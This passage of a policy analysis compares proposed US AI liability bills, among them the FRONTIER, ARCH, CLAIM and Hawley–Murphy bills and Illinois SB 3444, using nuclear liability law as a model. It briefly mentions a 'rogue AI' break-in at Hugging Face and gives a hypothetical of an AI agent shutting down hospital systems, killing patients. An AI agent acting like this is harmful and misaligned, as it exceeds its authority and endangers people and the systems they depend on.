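The bill contains no liability cap or compensation fund, but it comes much closer than SB 3444 to the licensing half of the nuclear system. Large developers would have to follow a published safety framework, pay for an annual independent audit and report serious incidents. Those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months would also have to retain a federally licensed outside body to assess their safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for 45 days and then for renewable 90-day periods.

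A developer could owe penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation of the safety rules, and up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order. The government, not victims, would collect these penalties. They apply whether or not anyone is hurt, so they can work even when no court could collect damages for a disaster.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and outside verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that generally applicable laws would survive. Victims could therefore still sue under ordinary negligence and product liability law, which applies to everyone. It is less clear whether the bill would block a state law that made only frontier developers strictly liable. Such a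 law would fall outside the three areas but would not be generally applicable, so developers would probably challenge it.

Trahan has since moved to weaken the preemption clause. She released a new summary on November 19 that would let more protective state laws stand. The full text was not yet public ten days later, when Broadband Breakfast reported the change in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was considering going ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

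Passing either version of the FRONTIER Act could end the protection in Illinois's SB 3444, even if Illinois had enacted the bill. SB 3444 would stop applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would probably impose such requirements.

Another House draft, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would preempt state laws on the development of AI models but preserve common law remedies, according to a summary by Michele Hujber. Common law is law made through judges' decisions, and it includes most negligence law. A patient could therefore still sue a careless developer, but a new state statute imposing strict liability for training models might be preempted.

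The Senate proposal is less clear. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. If victims could sue for breach of the federal duty, the bill might leave them better off than they are now. If only an agency could enforce the duty and the override reached damages claims, they would be worse off.

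Anthropic's draft federal bill needs the same check. Even without a liability cap, a broad preemption clause could remove state claims, and a clause treating compliance with federal rules as proof of reasonable care could defeat them. The claim that the bill leaves liability untouched would be right if the draft expressly preserved state damages claims under both statutes and common law, and did not treat compliance as proof of reasonable care. The claim remains unproven until someone can quote the clauses that do this.

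### A model bill that makes developers pay for everything

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. Its harm thresholds are almost the same as those in SB 3444, but it uses them to impose liability rather than limit it. Frontier developers would be strictly liable when a model kills 100 or more people, substantially injures or sickens 500 or more, or does over $1 billion of property damage. They would also be strictly liable for a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, whatever it costs. The bill does not cap liability.

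Suppose an AI agent shuts down hospital systems on its own and 150 patients die, and the developer had published and followed its safety protocol but was careless. The developer would owe the families nothing under SB 3444, but full damages under the ARCH Act, which would not require them to prove carelessness. If 99 patients died instead, the deaths alone would not trigger either bill's special rule, and the families would have to prove negligence under ordinary law.

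Deaths, injuries and property damage count toward the ARCH thresholds if they occur within 12 months, even in separate accidents. This rule suits harm that builds up slowly, but the first families to sue may not know whether the total will reach 100. Their lawyers would have to claim negligence as well and keep the strict liability claim in reserve. It helps that the bill gives them six years to sue after discovering an injury.

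The ARCH Act also tries to stop developers from passing the cost to others:

- Everyone in the "chain of development" is jointly liable, including the maker of the original model and any frontier developer that substantially retrained it. Victims can collect the whole amount from one of them, which can then recover a share from the rest.
- A company that controls a developer's decisions from day to day counts as a developer itself. A parent could not easily put a dangerous model in a thinly funded subsidiary, as some reactor owners' corporate structures allow.
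- A developer that releases its model's weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy for five years.
- Contracts cannot waive a victim's rights or make a customer pay the developer's damages.

The last rule matters because developers are shifting responsibility the other way, onto their customers. According to the law firm Dickinson Wright's article *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a major provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

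Deployers, cloud providers and users would not be liable under the ARCH Act, although other laws would still apply to them. This resembles nuclear channeling, except that the Act would not require AI developers to carry insurance, as nuclear operators must.

The bill's drafting needs work. Its rules on released weights and exempt companies refer to a "high-capability" model, but the bill defines only a "frontier" model, and developers would exploit the difference. The bill also applies if anyone could access the model from within the state, which could let one state's law govern a disaster on another continent, though courts would probably narrow that. A state that passed the bill might also face federal opposition, since a December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues in Broadband Breakfast's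 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the administration cannot preempt state laws by itself.

### Senators and Trahan respond to rogue agents

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face gave Congress a concrete case to consider in debating AI liability. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability rules as other manufacturers. Democrats on the panel shared his doubts about voluntary promises. Richard Blumenthal dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that the White House had obtained from AI companies, saying that a company could stop feeling bound by it (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

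The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Someone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would be liable. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers would face civil and criminal liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards.

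For developers, "reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" are close to ordinary negligence rather than strict liability, even though Hawley summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The main change is that the standard would apply under a federal hacking law, with prison as a possible penalty. A developer could still defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable, though that is hard for a jury to judge when experts disagree about what works.

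*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Trahan's CLAIM Act, released in draft on October 7, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) groups the draft with the Hawley–Murphy bill among proposals for a new right to sue over hacking by AI agents. Together with the FRONTIER Act, the CLAIM Act would give Trahan a package of federal oversight and private lawsuits. Weil has recommended roughly the same combination, but with an insurance requirement.

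Two earlier proposals are broader. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers for property damage, injury, financial loss and psychological harm. It would also make contract terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) likewise treats AI systems as products and sets separate rules for developers and deployers.

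Democrats will hold the House by at least 259 to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 from January, according to Lau and colleagues, but supporters will have to reintroduce all these bills. Democrats will be four votes short of the 60 needed to end Senate debate on an ordinary bill, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. A liability law would need Republican votes, so Hawley's support for one is more useful to Democrats than another Democratic sponsor would be.

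### Whether victims could collect

The ARCH Act's opening findings state that no victim or downstream company could absorb the losses from a catastrophe or insure against them, but the bill does not require developers to show that they could do either.

That omission matters little if a developer with $100 billion in assets causes a $10 billion accident, because the developer could pay for it in full. In a $500 billion accident, victims would recover at most 20 cents on the dollar. They might get less, because lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centers, are paid before accident victims in bankruptcy. If secured lenders took $40 billion, the remaining $60 billion would cover at most 12 cents on the dollar, and victims would have to share it with other creditors.

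Joint liability helps victims when a company with little money builds on a richer company's model. Suppose a start-up with $50 million retrains a large developer's model, using enough computing to count as a frontier developer itself, and the retrained model causes $20 billion of damage. Victims could collect the full amount from the original developer if its work was a proximate cause of the harm. Joint liability adds nothing when one company built the model alone, because the ARCH Act does not make competitors pay for one another's accidents as the nuclear pool does.

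The AI LEAD Act addresses insolvency more directly. A deployer can ask a court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). So if the developer has gone bankrupt, the hospital or business that used the system can be kept in the case, provided the victim has a valid claim against it. The court would have to judge solvency against all the claims from a disaster, because a developer that could pay the first plaintiff might be bankrupt by the hundredth.

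Criminal penalties don't depend on a firm's assets. An executive facing prison under the Hawley–Murphy bill has a reason to be careful even if the company could never pay damages, although prosecutors would have to prove their case beyond reasonable doubt. Suspending a model under the FRONTIER Act can also prevent harm regardless of what the firm can pay, if officials recognize the danger in time.

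Uncapped liability is therefore useful for accidents that cost between $1 billion and the most the developer can raise, a range in which SB 3444 would often give victims nothing. For larger accidents, it needs to be backed by compulsory insurance or another guarantee of payment. None of SB 3444, the RISE Act, the FRONTIER Act or the ARCH Act requires such a guarantee. A legislature could fill this gap by requiring developers to prove each year that they can pay a stated sum.

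### The bills side by side

The Price-Anderson Act appears first for comparison. "Unclear" marks a point on which the sponsors' public descriptions are too brief to support an answer.

| Law or bill | Effect on liability | Size of loss | Who pays victims | What the firm must do | Other law displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, large reactors | Caps it for everyone liable | Above $16.3 billion | Insurers and reactor owners, up to the cap | Hold a license, buy insurance, owe retrospective premiums | Claims above the cap |
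| Illinois SB 3444 | Removes it for frontier developers that were not reckless | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Nobody, unless another party is liable | Publish a safety protocol and report, or qualify another way | Illinois claims against developers for critical harms |
| RISE Act | Removes it for errors in professional use, unless the developer was reckless | Any | The professional, if at fault | Publish and update technical documents, warn professionals | State claims over such errors, except fraud and knowing misrepresentation |
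| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Leaves it to ordinary law | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Whoever is liable under ordinary law | Safety framework, audits, incident reports, outside verification for the largest firms | New state duties in three areas of frontier safety |
| ARCH Act | Makes frontier developers strictly liable | 100 deaths, 500 injuries, over $1 billion, or disrupted infrastructure | Developers, as far as their assets go | Pay for the harm, with no insurance duty | None, apart from contract terms that shift liability |
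| Hawley–Murphy bill | Adds civil and criminal liability for agents' hacking | Unclear | Developers and operators at fault | Install reasonable safeguards | Unclear |
| CLAIM Act draft | Makes it easier for third parties to sue developers | Unclear | Developers found liable | Unclear | Unclear |
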